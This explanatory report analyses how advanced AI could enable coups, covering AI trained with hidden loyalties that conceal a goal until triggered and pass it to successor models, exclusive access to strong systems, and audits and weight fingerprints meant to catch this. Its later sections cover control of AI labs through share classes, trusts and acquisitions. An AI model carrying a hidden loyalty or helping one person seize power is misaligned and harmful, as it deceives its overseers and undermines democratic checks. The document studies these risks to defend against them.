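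This is why plotters so often go to the state broadcaster. According to a review of Singh's book in War on the Rocks, the claim that the coup has succeeded and has the support of the important commanders matters because it can become true if people believe it. Singh explains in an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019) that everyone who hears a broadcast knows everyone else has heard it too, an effect that social media posts don't have.

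The method can fail, as it did in Benin in December 2025, when soldiers announced on state television that they had removed the president, but loyal troops, with Nigerian help, defeated them the same day. On August 29, 2026, mutineers in Niger attacked the presidential palace, the state broadcaster and an air base, according to PRS Group's *Niger Coup Attempt & ICRG Risk Metrics*. The Presidential Guard regained control, reportedly with help from Africa Corps, a Russian force. The Russians probably had little reason to care which side Niger's officers expected to win. A ruler who has forces from outside the national army is harder to overthrow by persuading that army's officers, and machine soldiers could give a ruler the same protection.

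### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, introduced the dataset that most researchers now use. They define a coup as an open, illegal attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the country's leader. An attempt succeeds if the plotters, or people acting for them, hold power for at least seven days.

Powell and Thyne have kept their coup data up to date. Zhu Qi's *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (2024) reports 491 attempts since 1950, about half of them successful. There was an attempt in about 4% of the more than 12,000 country-years covered (a country-year is one country observed for one year). *Leadership Transitions and Survival* reports 245 successes between 1950 and 2024, or about 2% of country-years. The success rate remains about half after the successful coups in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in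 late 2025 and the failed attempts in Benin and Niger. These totals may change, since Powell and Thyne announced in August 2026 that substantial revisions were coming.

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* uses a broader definition and starts in 1945. By early 2026 it had recorded 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts, a success rate of 54%. It also lists 281 conspiracies that never became attempts. Including them lowers the rate to 41%, and many other plots must have gone undiscovered. A success rate of one-half therefore applies to plotters who thought their chances were good enough to go ahead.

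The risk of a coup varies greatly between countries. Intelpoint's *While Sudan records the highest coup attempts in Africa (18)* counts 226 attempts in Africa from 1950 to 2025, while mature democracies have had very few. The data also leave out two routes to power that matter for AGI. They exclude a president who gradually removes every limit on the office, because this does not unseat the country's leader, and the head of a private company, who is outside the state elite.

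### The human checks that AI could remove

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could end this dependence, even in established democracies. Their report for Forethought, an organization that researches the transition to very powerful AI, concerns systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. They identify three risk factors.

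One risk is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a single leader, because it would remove the check that people provide when they refuse orders. A soldier may decline to fire on a crowd, and an official may resign or warn a journalist, but AI trained to put the leader's instructions first would do none of these. Davidson and colleagues do not expect developers to build such systems by default. They expect pressure to make military and government AI follow the law, but think a leader could overcome it, especially in a war scare. In one of their scenarios, robots that replace soldiers are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody has clearly decided which takes priority.

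People plotting a coup have to recruit others, and anyone they approach may report them. An AI system with a hidden loyalty could remove that risk by appearing to serve an institution while secretly working for one person. If that system helped build the next generation, it could pass the loyalty on, and the army might eventually use the affected systems. Engineers would normally have a chance to notice, but there might be few of them left if AI did most of the development work. Researchers have already trained models to conceal a goal until a certain condition is met. In 2025, Forethought described this kind of deception as basic and easy to discover, but expected it to become much harder to detect.

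The third factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems, which removes the check that capable opponents provide. If a president, the opposition and the courts all have equally good AI advice, each can spot what the others are planning and respond. Someone with sole access to far better AI could outmaneuver them, and would not have to hire human experts who might blow the whistle. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that build them, where outsiders know little about how they are used. It warns that a company could accumulate power without anyone noticing.

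These factors can reinforce each other. For example, a chief executive whose AI engineers obey every instruction could order them to build hidden loyalties into the next model.

AI could also help plotters keep power after they have taken it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power because discontent had spread through so much of society. The rulers needed the cooperation of people they could not easily replace. With enough capable AI, they might not have needed those people. AI would also protect the new ruler from the next coup, since there would be fewer officers for plotters to recruit.

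### A president, a general and a chief executive

| Plotter | Already has | Still lacks | Most useful kind of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Legal authority and public recognition | Freedom from courts, the legislature and unwilling staff | Openly loyal AI |
| Military officer | Troops and influence over other officers | Legal authority over the state | Exclusive access to AI for strategy or hacking |
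| Head of an AI company | The strongest models | Armed force and legal authority | AI with hidden loyalties |

A head of state starts with an advantage in the coordination game, because officers already expect one another to obey the president. Even without AI, Davidson considers gradual power grabs by elected leaders a greater danger in mature democracies than military coups. Venezuela went from a fairly healthy democracy to an authoritarian state over decades, and many leaders who evade term limits use similar methods. A US president could also argue openly for loyal AI, since the Constitution makes the president commander in chief. Davidson thinks the spirit of the Constitution forbids an army of robots that obeys only one person, but he is not confident that its wording does.

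Soldiers lead most coups, and high-ranking officers are the largest group among the leaders, according to *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026). Senior generals also succeed more often than junior officers because they know more people and have more influence over them. AI could help generals if the whole army relied on one system for advice. In a scenario from the Forethought report, a few officers gain control of such a system and use it to tell everyone that the coup has already succeeded. This would serve the same purpose as Singh's radio broadcast, and would probably be more convincing. But automation could also weaken generals. If weapons take orders directly from the president, a general has fewer troops to bring to a coup.

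The head of an AI company could use the firm to seize control of a state. Arms manufacturers have long had powerful weapons, but Davidson knows of none that used them to seize power in its own country. They need soldiers to operate the weapons, and governments buy from several competing firms. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and if one lab's AI designed most of them, buying from several manufacturers would offer little protection. Davidson's nearest precedent is an American fruit company that helped arrange a coup in a poor country, which is quite different from a lab overthrowing the US government.

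A company's chief executive would have to keep the plan secret for years. Someone might test an old copy of the model with better tools and find the loyalty. The military would also use hundreds of specialized systems, and a lab's general model would have to influence the design of many of them without contractors noticing. Davidson calls this a serious technical obstacle that may be insurmountable.

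Hidden loyalties would also make replacing the head of a company less effective. A board can dismiss a chief executive, as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, and AI that obeyed "the chief executive" would then obey the successor. If the AI secretly obeyed the dismissed person instead, that person would keep control of it.

### How likely is it?

In the AXRP interview, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, about the same as his estimate for a takeover by AI itself. He called the number "very made up" and gave no time frame.

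Davidson considered it fairly likely that a very small number of companies would build superintelligent AI and that the government could gain a lot of control over it if it tried. For a coup to happen, someone at the top would also have to attempt something outrageous before others had put safeguards in place, and the attempt would have to work. He suggested roughly 40% for each of these two steps, which gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. Using 30% for each gives 9%, and using 50% gives 25%. He also wondered whether his 10% estimate was too low, because a president and a company are separate routes to a coup.

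Historical coup rates cannot establish how likely an AI-enabled coup is, because the argument is that AI would remove the conditions that have kept coups rare in countries like the United States. Davidson's estimate reflects how plausible he finds that argument. He thinks the danger is greater in China and Russia, whose leaders already face few checks.

### Objections and replies

Competition between labs is an obvious obstacle to a coup. Two labs that build their models separately could inspect each other's systems, and Davidson agrees that a second lab would bring much of the benefit of competition. But he worries that there may not be a comparable second lab. Training costs are rising, AI that speeds up AI research could widen a small lead, and a government might merge the labs into one project. At the end of 2026, though, five American labs and several Chinese ones are still competing.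 Competition is less useful against a president, because a rival lab cannot install its own AI on robots that the government owns.

A plotter also needs hardware, because software alone cannot occupy a parliament. Davidson and colleagues reply that armies will automate to keep up with their rivals, and that a coup needs only a small part of the armed forces if the rest stand aside. They also consider a company that secretly builds its own robot army. In the interview, Davidson acknowledged that seizing power this way, without AI in any official institution, depends on more speculative claims about what superintelligence could do. The hardware objection therefore seems strong for a coup by a company, as long as people still do most of the fighting. It is weaker for a coup by a president, who can do a great deal of damage through tax offices, prosecutors and the police.

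A plotter might not be able to trust the AI. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, argued that anyone who could train a model to hide its loyalty should worry that it was also hiding a different goal from them. Even a 5% chance of that might deter a chief executive with a comfortable life. Davidson replied that the company could have private tests the model had never learned to pass, and that a company willing to sell the model to everyone had presumably already accepted some risk. But he granted that a plotter would want to push the AI into the military faster than other companies did, and that a company that feared its own AI might hesitate.

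The law may also hinder a coup. American soldiers swear loyalty to the Constitution, and courts can block an illegal order. But a court ruling works only if people carry it out, and the legal status of a fully automated army is unclear. AI laws may also cover a company's internal use of its own systems. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European legal texts on AI and found that "deploy" could usually be read to include such use. Regulators could use that reading to ask what a lab is doing with an unreleased model, though they would first have to know that the model existed.

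### What changed in 2026

Exclusive access was mostly a prediction in 2025, but in spring 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave selected organizations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

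This was close to what Forethought had recommended for AI with strong hacking abilities. It also meant a private company decided which organizations were important enough to protect. Some commentators on coup risk now worry more about who controls access to such models and less about AI seizing power by itself.

They have also lowered their estimates of how many people a plot would need. A small group with a model like Mythos could disrupt important networks during a political crisis without recruiting a large team of hackers. That seems right, but disrupting a government is easier than replacing it. On Singh's account, officers would still have to believe that the plotters were winning, and if the networks failed, many might wait for orders from the existing government. As other labs catch up, more groups will be able to attempt such attacks, though defenders will also have better tools.

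### Proposed safeguards

Forethought's main proposal is to train AI to follow the law and serve an institution's official purpose, whoever is in charge. When a minister left office, the ministry's AI would stop taking that person's orders. Forethought also recommends that no single person command enough autonomous weapons to carry out a coup. Orders could pass through human officers who each control a small number of machines, or require approval from several senior officials.

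The hard cases are those where people disagree about what the law requires. AI that always deferred to a supreme court would let the judges seize power. Davidson suggests having the AI predict what the judges would decide if they were acting in good faith. This still would not stop a leader who changed the law first, as most leaders who evade term limits do.

Obedience to the law can also entrench the existing order. Filan pointed out that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson accepted that even a careful attempt to build law-abiding AI might make too much permanent, and said that automating an army means deciding in advance whom it will support in a constitutional crisis.

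Audits are meant to find hidden loyalties. Forethought wants independent auditors to examine a model's internal workings, its training data and ideally the code that produced it. It also wants the lab to record a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Regular checks would then show whether the model in use is still the one the auditors examined. Davidson later suggested storing a copy of the weights in a secure place outside the lab. The copy might pass every test today, but a plotter would have to worry that tests developed over the next five years could find the hidden loyalty.

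Auditing is difficult because auditors may have weaker AI than the lab they audit. Davidson says much of the existing research looks for goals that a model acquired by accident, and very little deals with someone who deliberately hides a loyalty in the model and knows which tests to expect.

Sharing access to AI counters exclusive control. Forethought recommends making strategic advice from AI widely available, but restricting weapons research and having several government bodies supervise it. When a system is too dangerous to release, employees, auditors and legislators from all major parties should still be able to use it or see how others use it. Trump's June 2026 order on early access to new models lets the executive branch examine them, which helps guard against a company but not against a president. Sharing also adds risk, since each additional user could leak or misuse the system.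 Stix and colleagues recommend that labs set different levels of access for their own staff, with one body overseeing decisions about internal use and another monitoring that use.

Using several suppliers helps only if their systems can stop one another. If each of ten independent suppliers has a 5% chance of delivering AI with a hidden loyalty, the chance that at least one does so is 40%. In Davidson's view, a tenth of the forces could be enough for a coup if they were loyal to the plotter and the rest did nothing, so dividing the work among ten suppliers could make a coup more likely. If every weapon instead needed approval from two systems made by different suppliers, both systems would have to be compromised, a chance of one in 400, and both would have to be loyal to the same plotter. The one-in-400 figure would not hold if both suppliers built their systems with the same lab's AI.

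Davidson and colleagues are wary of merging the labs into one government project, because nobody outside it would have AI good enough to check its work. In the interview, though, Davidson said a carefully designed project could be safer than the current situation, in which little constrains the companies or the president. He would still prefer several regulated labs.

A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that many people who would take an easy chance to seize power would not work for years to create one, and that other powerful people would resist losing their own access. This argument is more convincing about a chief executive, whom the government can investigate, than about a president who appoints the investigators.

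## How founders and chief executives of AI companies lose or pass on control

The head of a company holds an office and may also hold votes as a shareholder. The board of directors appoints the chief executive, can remove them, and chooses a successor if they resign or die, so heirs have no claim to the office. Votes belong to whoever owns the shares, and an owner can sell the shares, give them away or leave them to heirs. The executor of the estate usually casts the votes until the heirs receive the shares. A chief executive who owns few shares can therefore lose control of the company in one board meeting, while a founder with most of the votes can usually replace directors who try to remove them.

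Incapacity is harder to handle because it has no clear date. Lee Kun-hee, the chairman of Samsung, had a heart attack in May 2014 and never returned to work, but kept the title until he died in October 2020. His son ran the group in the meantime. A founder in a coma also keeps their votes, though a trustee or someone with power of attorney may be able to cast them.

### How often founders lose the top job

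Noam Wasserman, then at Harvard Business School, studied 212 American start-ups in *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008). By the time the companies were three years old, half of the founders were no longer chief executive, an average loss of about 21% a year, compared with about 12% for chief executives in the S&P 500. Fewer than a quarter still led their company when it first sold shares to the public. Four out of five founders who left the post did not do so by choice.

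A founder's success can hasten their replacement as chief executive. In a study of 202 internet start-ups, *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* (2003), Wasserman found that founders were more likely to lose the post after finishing their product and after raising a round of money. Selling a finished product takes skills the founder may lack, and each round usually gives investors more votes and board seats.

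*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2018) examines whether replacing founders helps start-ups. Start-ups that replaced a founder did worse on average, but investors tend to step in when a company is already in trouble. Ewens and Marx therefore used changes that 14 states made between 1995 and 2016 to their rules on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival. Where these agreements are easier to enforce, outside managers are harder to hire, so fewer founders are replaced, for a reason unrelated to the company's performance. On this comparison, replacement improved a start-up's performance. The result applies to cases where the supply of managers determined whether a founder was replaced, and the study measured commercial success, which is a poor guide to whether a new leader would use an AGI more carefully.

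Frontier labs have weakened the link between raising money and losing control. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic's stock in a private sale alongside the public offering in November 2026. None of their new shares carried votes on general matters. Investors who put in that much money would normally expect a say in who runs the company.

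### What happens when a chief executive dies suddenly

Boards often dismiss chief executives because a company is failing, so its later results are weak evidence of the dismissal's effect. A sudden death allows a cleaner comparison. Becker and Hvide (*Do Entrepreneurs Matter?*, 2013) compared young Norwegian firms whose founders had died with similar firms whose founders had lived. The deaths reduced sales by about 60% on average and employment by about 17%. Most of these firms were small, and the effect on a lab with thousands of employees would probably be much smaller.

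When the chief executive of a large company dies unexpectedly, its share price may rise or fall. Quigley, Crossland and Campbell, in *Shareholder Perceptions of the Changing Impact of CEOs* (2017), examined 240 such deaths at listed American firms between 1950 and 2009. Share prices moved more sharply, up or down, after the later deaths, which suggests that investors have come to think it matters more who is in charge. In *An Analysis of the Stock Price Reaction to Sudden Executive Deaths* (1985), Johnson, Magee and colleagues found that prices tended to rise when the executive who died was a founder. Investors apparently thought that some founders had stayed too long and that nobody could remove them. But the sample contained only about fifty deaths, and few of them were of founders.

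*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) found that Danish firms became less profitable when their chief executives were in hospital, especially in industries that depend on skilled staff. Hospital stays by other senior managers had no similar effect.

### OpenAI in November 2023

Under OpenAI's rules, Sam Altman was easier to remove than most chief executives. The company was controlled by a nonprofit board whose six members chose their own successors, and investors could not vote any of them out. Altman held no shares that could have protected him. On November 17, 2023, four directors (Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman of the board, and Brockman resigned within hours.

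The directors then had trouble finding a replacement. They first appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who soon sided with Altman. Two days later they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Many of them also stood to lose money if a planned sale of employee shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, fell through.

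D'Angelo stayed on the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined it. Altman regained his seat in March 2024. Stokel-Walker reports that an outside review had by then concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had led to the dismissal.

No court or investor overruled OpenAI's directors, but they lacked a successor whom the staff would accept. Microsoft's offer to hire the staff made their threat to leave believable, because Microsoft had the computers and the license to OpenAI's technology that they needed to continue much of their work. If they had left, the board would have kept the model weights but few people able to develop them further.

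If AI did most of a lab's research, a board could dismiss a chief executive with less fear of a staff walkout. But a chief executive who held the access credentials could defy the board with far fewer loyal staff than Altman needed.

### OpenAI since the restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation through a special Class N share, separate from its 26% stake. According to Bracy, this share also gives the Foundation sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a term the company's articles do not define.

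Removing Altman could now take two steps. The company's directors can dismiss him, and if they refuse, the Foundation can replace them with people who will. Since most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, many of the same people would vote both times. Stokel-Walker mentions two exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

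If Altman died, his heirs would inherit no right to choose directors. The company's board would appoint the next chief executive, and the Foundation's remaining directors would fill his seat on its board. The Foundation has no shareholders, so its directors can choose their own successors indefinitely.

Daily management of OpenAI changed hands in 2026 without any of these mechanisms. Altman remains chief executive, but Brockman, who returned with him in 2023, now runs the company day to day, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that draws on reporting by The Verge. Brockman's role grew as other executives left. He took over products in the spring, when Fidji Simo, who ran product deployment, went on medical leave. Simo formally stepped down in July, and a reorganization then gave Brockman nearly all of the commercial business. In August, the chief revenue officer and the longtime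 chief operating officer each left or announced their departure.

Brockman answers only to Altman. A board that wanted to remove Altman would now have fewer senior people to replace him with, and the obvious candidate is Brockman, who resigned in protest when the board fired Altman in 2023.

### Anthropic's share classes and its trust

Anthropic's prospectus divides the rights that usually come with a share among five classes of stock.

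| Class | Holder | Vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | The founders' holding company | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
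| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |

There is only one Class F share, and issuing more stock does not dilute its 50.1%. The founders' holding company has seven members: Dario Amodei (Anthropic's chief executive), his sister Daniela Amodei (its president), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of them decides how to vote, so any four can direct the vote (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

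Lichtenberg notes that a co-founder could also part with 98% of their shares and still help direct the Class F vote. At Meta, by contrast, Zuckerberg's power depends on keeping a large block of stock.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that if most of the remaining founders cannot agree, the holding company generally has to split its votes in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders. This leaves the decision to the other shareholders. If Class A shareholders vote 60% for a proposal and 40% against, for example, the Class F votes also divide 60–40, and the proposal passes by the same percentage margin as it would have without them.

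The founders would still have some influence over the result, since each owned about 240 million Class A shares when the company filed. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, adds that two charities have irrevocably given Dario Amodei the right to vote their shares. But the founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stock, and they will lose those votes unless the recipients make similar arrangements.

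The general vote fills only the three board seats that the trust does not. The trust can elect and remove its four directors, although Zinner reports that one of those seats needs an additional approval. The board appoints the chief executive, so the trust's four directors could in principle dismiss Dario Amodei even if every founder objected. However, Popular AI notes that the prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy.

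The trust has five positions, one of them vacant at the time of the final prospectus. The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. Terms last a year, and trustees can renew them without limit. If renewals follow the same majority rule, three allies on a full trust could gain control of all five positions within about a year by refusing to renew the other two trustees and choosing their replacements. The founders helped select the first trustees but have no formal vote on later ones.

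A trust that can appoint most of a company's directors can still lose its majority if its trustees leave a seat empty. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) counted three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders shortly before the company went public. The seventh seat, which belonged to the trust, had been vacant since a director resigned in May. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. While the seat was vacant, the trust's nominees therefore could not have outvoted Amodei and his allies on most questions.

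Employees hold Class E shares, which carry votes on a set of specified protections but not in the general election for the three founder-controlled seats. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That would give staff a legal means of applying the kind of pressure that OpenAI's employees applied in 2023. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, staff who wanted him back could vote with the founders as well as threaten to leave. Leaving could weaken their position, because Rijo reports that employees who join a competitor lose their Class E stock.

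### If Anthropic's founders left one by one

The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have been in the holding company for 90 days. Until then, each departure changes how many of the remaining founders are needed to direct the 50.1%.

| Founders remaining | Needed to direct the Class F vote | Effect of an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | None possible if all take a side |
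| 6 | 4 | A 3–3 split follows the Class A vote |
| 5 | 3 | None possible if all take a side |
| 4 | 3 | A 2–2 split follows the Class A vote |
| 3 | 2 | None possible if all take a side |
| 2 | 2, for up to 90 days | A 1–1 split follows the Class A vote |

If Olah left first, the other six would still need four votes, so three of them could now block the rest and send a decision to the Class A shareholders. If Clark and Brown then left, any two of the four remaining founders could do the same. If Kaplan left next, only McCandlish and the Amodeis, who are brother and sister, would remain. Two of the three could direct a majority of the general vote, so the Amodeis could do so whenever they agreed.

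McCandlish would then be unable to outvote the Amodeis, but if he left, the 90-day limit on their majority would start to run. After those 90 days, Class A shareholders would elect the three directors whom the founders had been choosing. The trust would still elect four, which is why Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic after enough founders have gone. He thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its current members are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

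How long this would take depends on how often founders leave. If each has the same constant rate of leaving, r, and they leave independently, the average wait until the fifth departure is

1/(7r) + 1/(6r) + 1/(5r) + 1/(4r) + 1/(3r) ≈ 1.09/r

because the first departure can come from any of seven people, the next from any of six, and so on. At a yearly chance of 4%, the guess used earlier for a secure founder, that is about 27 years. At 12% it is between eight and nine. With the 4% figure, a founder who held all the votes alone would have a 44% chance of still being there after 20 years, while the chance that at least three of seven remain is about 67%. Pooling the votes makes the founders' control last longer over such periods, though no single founder can count on directing it.

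The founders are unlikely to leave independently of one another, however. Most of them left OpenAI at around the same time to start Anthropic, and a serious dispute could lead several to leave together again. Five departures in one year would end the founders' majority, as would five spread over a generation, but would leave far less time to prepare.

### When the founder of Meta, Alphabet or SpaceX dies

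Meta has warned investors that if Mark Zuckerberg still controls the company when he dies, control may pass to a successor he has designated. That person would not need the board's approval or any experience of running a company. Estate tax could weaken the successor's control, because the top federal rate is 40% and Meta's ten-vote shares generally become one-vote shares when the owner sells them. If all of Zuckerberg's 61% of the votes came from such shares and his estate sold 40% of them, it would be left with about 47% of the votes. However, bequests to a spouse or a charity are exempt from the tax, so good planning could preserve the majority.

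Under Alphabet's charter, inherited from Google, a founder's ten-vote shares become one-vote shares at death, so heirs do not receive the extra votes. Page and Brin can delay this change for up to nine months by arranging for the survivor to vote the dead founder's shares, or for a trustee they have named to vote both founders' shares if they die at the same time. If the two hold equal numbers of ten-vote shares, one founder's death would eventually leave the other with about 35% of the votes, compared with the 52.7% they held together. The survivor could still influence most decisions but could not make them alone.

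If Musk's ten-vote shares in SpaceX, which now owns xAI, keep their extra votes after his death, the executor of his estate could elect most of the board, and through it choose who runs xAI, before any heir received a share. If the shares convert as Alphabet's do, the other shareholders would have more say in that choice. Musk said in 2023 that he had told his companies' boards whom he would recommend to take over in an emergency, and that he thought it a mistake to give his children shares automatically. The directors do not have to follow his recommendation, and whoever controls his shares could replace them.

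## Acquisitions of AI labs and promises of independence

A founder can also give up control while alive and healthy, by selling the company. Founders who sell a lab often ask the buyer to promise that the lab will keep its own leaders, or that nobody will use its technology for certain purposes. Buyers have reason to agree because they usually want the founders to stay. But such a promise is hard to enforce once the buyer owns the lab.

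### Why the owner usually has the last word

No contract can list every decision that will come up. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, give the example of a publisher who orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer and later wants a second print run, which the contract doesn't mention. The owner of the printing press then decides whether to print more. The right to make any decision about an asset that a contract has not settled is called a residual control right, and whoever buys a company acquires these rights over its assets.

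A buyer might promise to interfere only when necessary, but Grossman and Hart argue that an owner "cannot commit himself to intervene selectively", because residual rights cover decisions that nobody could describe in advance. For example, a lab sold in 2014 could hardly have specified who would decide how to respond to ChatGPT.

A contract can still take a particular right away from the owner if a court could tell when the owner had broken the contract. A clause that keeps a lab's headquarters in London until 2030 meets this condition. A clause that stops the buyer from controlling AGI is much weaker, because someone has to decide when a system counts as AGI, and whoever decides has much of the power. Grossman and Hart's model covers a single deal, so it leaves out reputation, which may lead a company that hopes to buy more start-ups to keep even a vague promise.

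*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) defines ownership more narrowly, as the right to exclude others from an asset. An owner can dismiss a lab's head of safety and keep everyone else, while a customer who dislikes how an independent lab works can only stop dealing with the whole lab.

Hart and Moore also show how owning things gives power over people. Suppose a chef on a yacht can spend 100 learning a cuisine that will be worth 240 to a tycoon, the only customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef has to split the 240 with both the skipper and the tycoon, and a third of it is only 80, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper is easy to replace, so the chef splits the 240 with the tycoon alone and gets 120, which makes the cuisine worth learning. AI researchers need computers and model weights as the chef needs the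 yacht, which gives them a reason to please whoever can lock them out, and after a sale the parent company can do that.

### What different promises are worth

| Form of promise | Who can enforce it | How the owner can escape it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Nobody, in most cases | Publish a new one | Google's 2018 pledge on weapons |
| Advisory board | Nobody, though members can resign | Ignore or close it | DeepMind Health's review panel |
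| Contract with the founders | The founders, who often now work for the owner | Get them to waive it, or pay damages | DeepMind's agreement on AGI |
| Contract with an outsider | The outsider, in court | Get the outsider's consent | OpenAI's memorandum with California |
| Separate legal entity with its own votes | The entity, by replacing directors | Win over the people who run it | The OpenAI Foundation |

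The forms are in rough order of strength, but the strength of each also depends on its details. An ethics board with contractual rights is about as strong as the contract, and a separate entity is weak if the owner picks its members. Stronger forms are harder to obtain in a sale because few buyers will pay full price for a company they cannot direct.

### DeepMind under Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Google bought it for $600 million in January 2014, according to *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 magazine article based on interviews with 25 people. Hassabis had spent much of 2013 negotiating to get Google's money and computers without coming under its control. Before the sale, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that it gave an ethics board control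 of any AGI DeepMind built. Another source said all three founders sat on the board, but the companies never made its membership public. Hassabis said in 2015 that the terms of the sale prohibited military and surveillance uses of DeepMind's technology, according to *Google scraps promise not to develop AI weapons*.

For several years Google interfered little. Besides the contract, Hassabis had leverage because many researchers were more loyal to him than to Google, and because successes such as AlphaGo's victory over a champion Go player in 2016 brought Google good publicity. But DeepMind depended on its parent's money. In 2017 it billed other Alphabet companies £54 million, spent £200 million on staff and lost £282 million.

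In November 2018 Google took over DeepMind Health, the division led by Suleyman that made software for British hospitals. Hodson found that the hospitals had only three days' notice. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind replied that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent, and that moving one would not let Google use the data in other products. As outside parties with their own contracts, the hospitals had a say in the transfer that the division's staff lacked.

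The division's review panel had no power to stop the move. One member, Mike Bracken, had resigned in December 2017 over concerns that the panel was mostly for show. Its chairman, Julian Huppert, defended the panel, saying members could speak publicly about what they found.

DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for legal autonomy. They proposed, among other options, a nonprofit-like structure, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks in April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation described in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. Google objected that it had put too much money into DeepMind, which had lost £477 million in 2019. A council made up mostly of senior Google executives would now review DeepMind's work. The reports did not make clear what had happened to the earlier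 ethics board. DeepMind said it still had "operational autonomy", but it had only as much as Google allowed. The founders' campaign suggests that they did not think the 2014 agreement was enough.

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Google wanted its researchers to work together on a competitor. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined Google DeepMind. DeepMind had been a separate lab whose work Google could use if it wished, but the new unit built Gemini, Google's main family of models, and in 2024 took over the team responsible for the Gemini app.

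In 2018, Google itself pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Thousands of employees had protested that year against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, and Google had given it up. In February 2025, Hassabis, who had once secured a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology, and the senior vice president James Manyika announced new principles without the pledge in a Google blog post, *Responsible AI*. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security. They also promised to respect widely accepted principles of international law and to weigh benefits against risks.

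In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for "any lawful governmental purpose". Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reports that the contract says the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, pointed out that "should not" places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. DeepMind staff learned of the deal from news stories.

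More than 600 Google employees had signed a letter against the negotiations. In May, some DeepMind staff in London asked Google to recognize two unions, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). They wanted the old pledge restored, an independent ethics body and the right to refuse work on moral grounds. The union reported 98% support, but only its members at DeepMind had voted. Employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their bargaining power since 2018.

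Nobody outside the companies knows whether the 2014 restriction on military use had lapsed, or whether it ever covered a model like Gemini. The terms were private, so the parties could have dropped or reinterpreted them without anyone else noticing.

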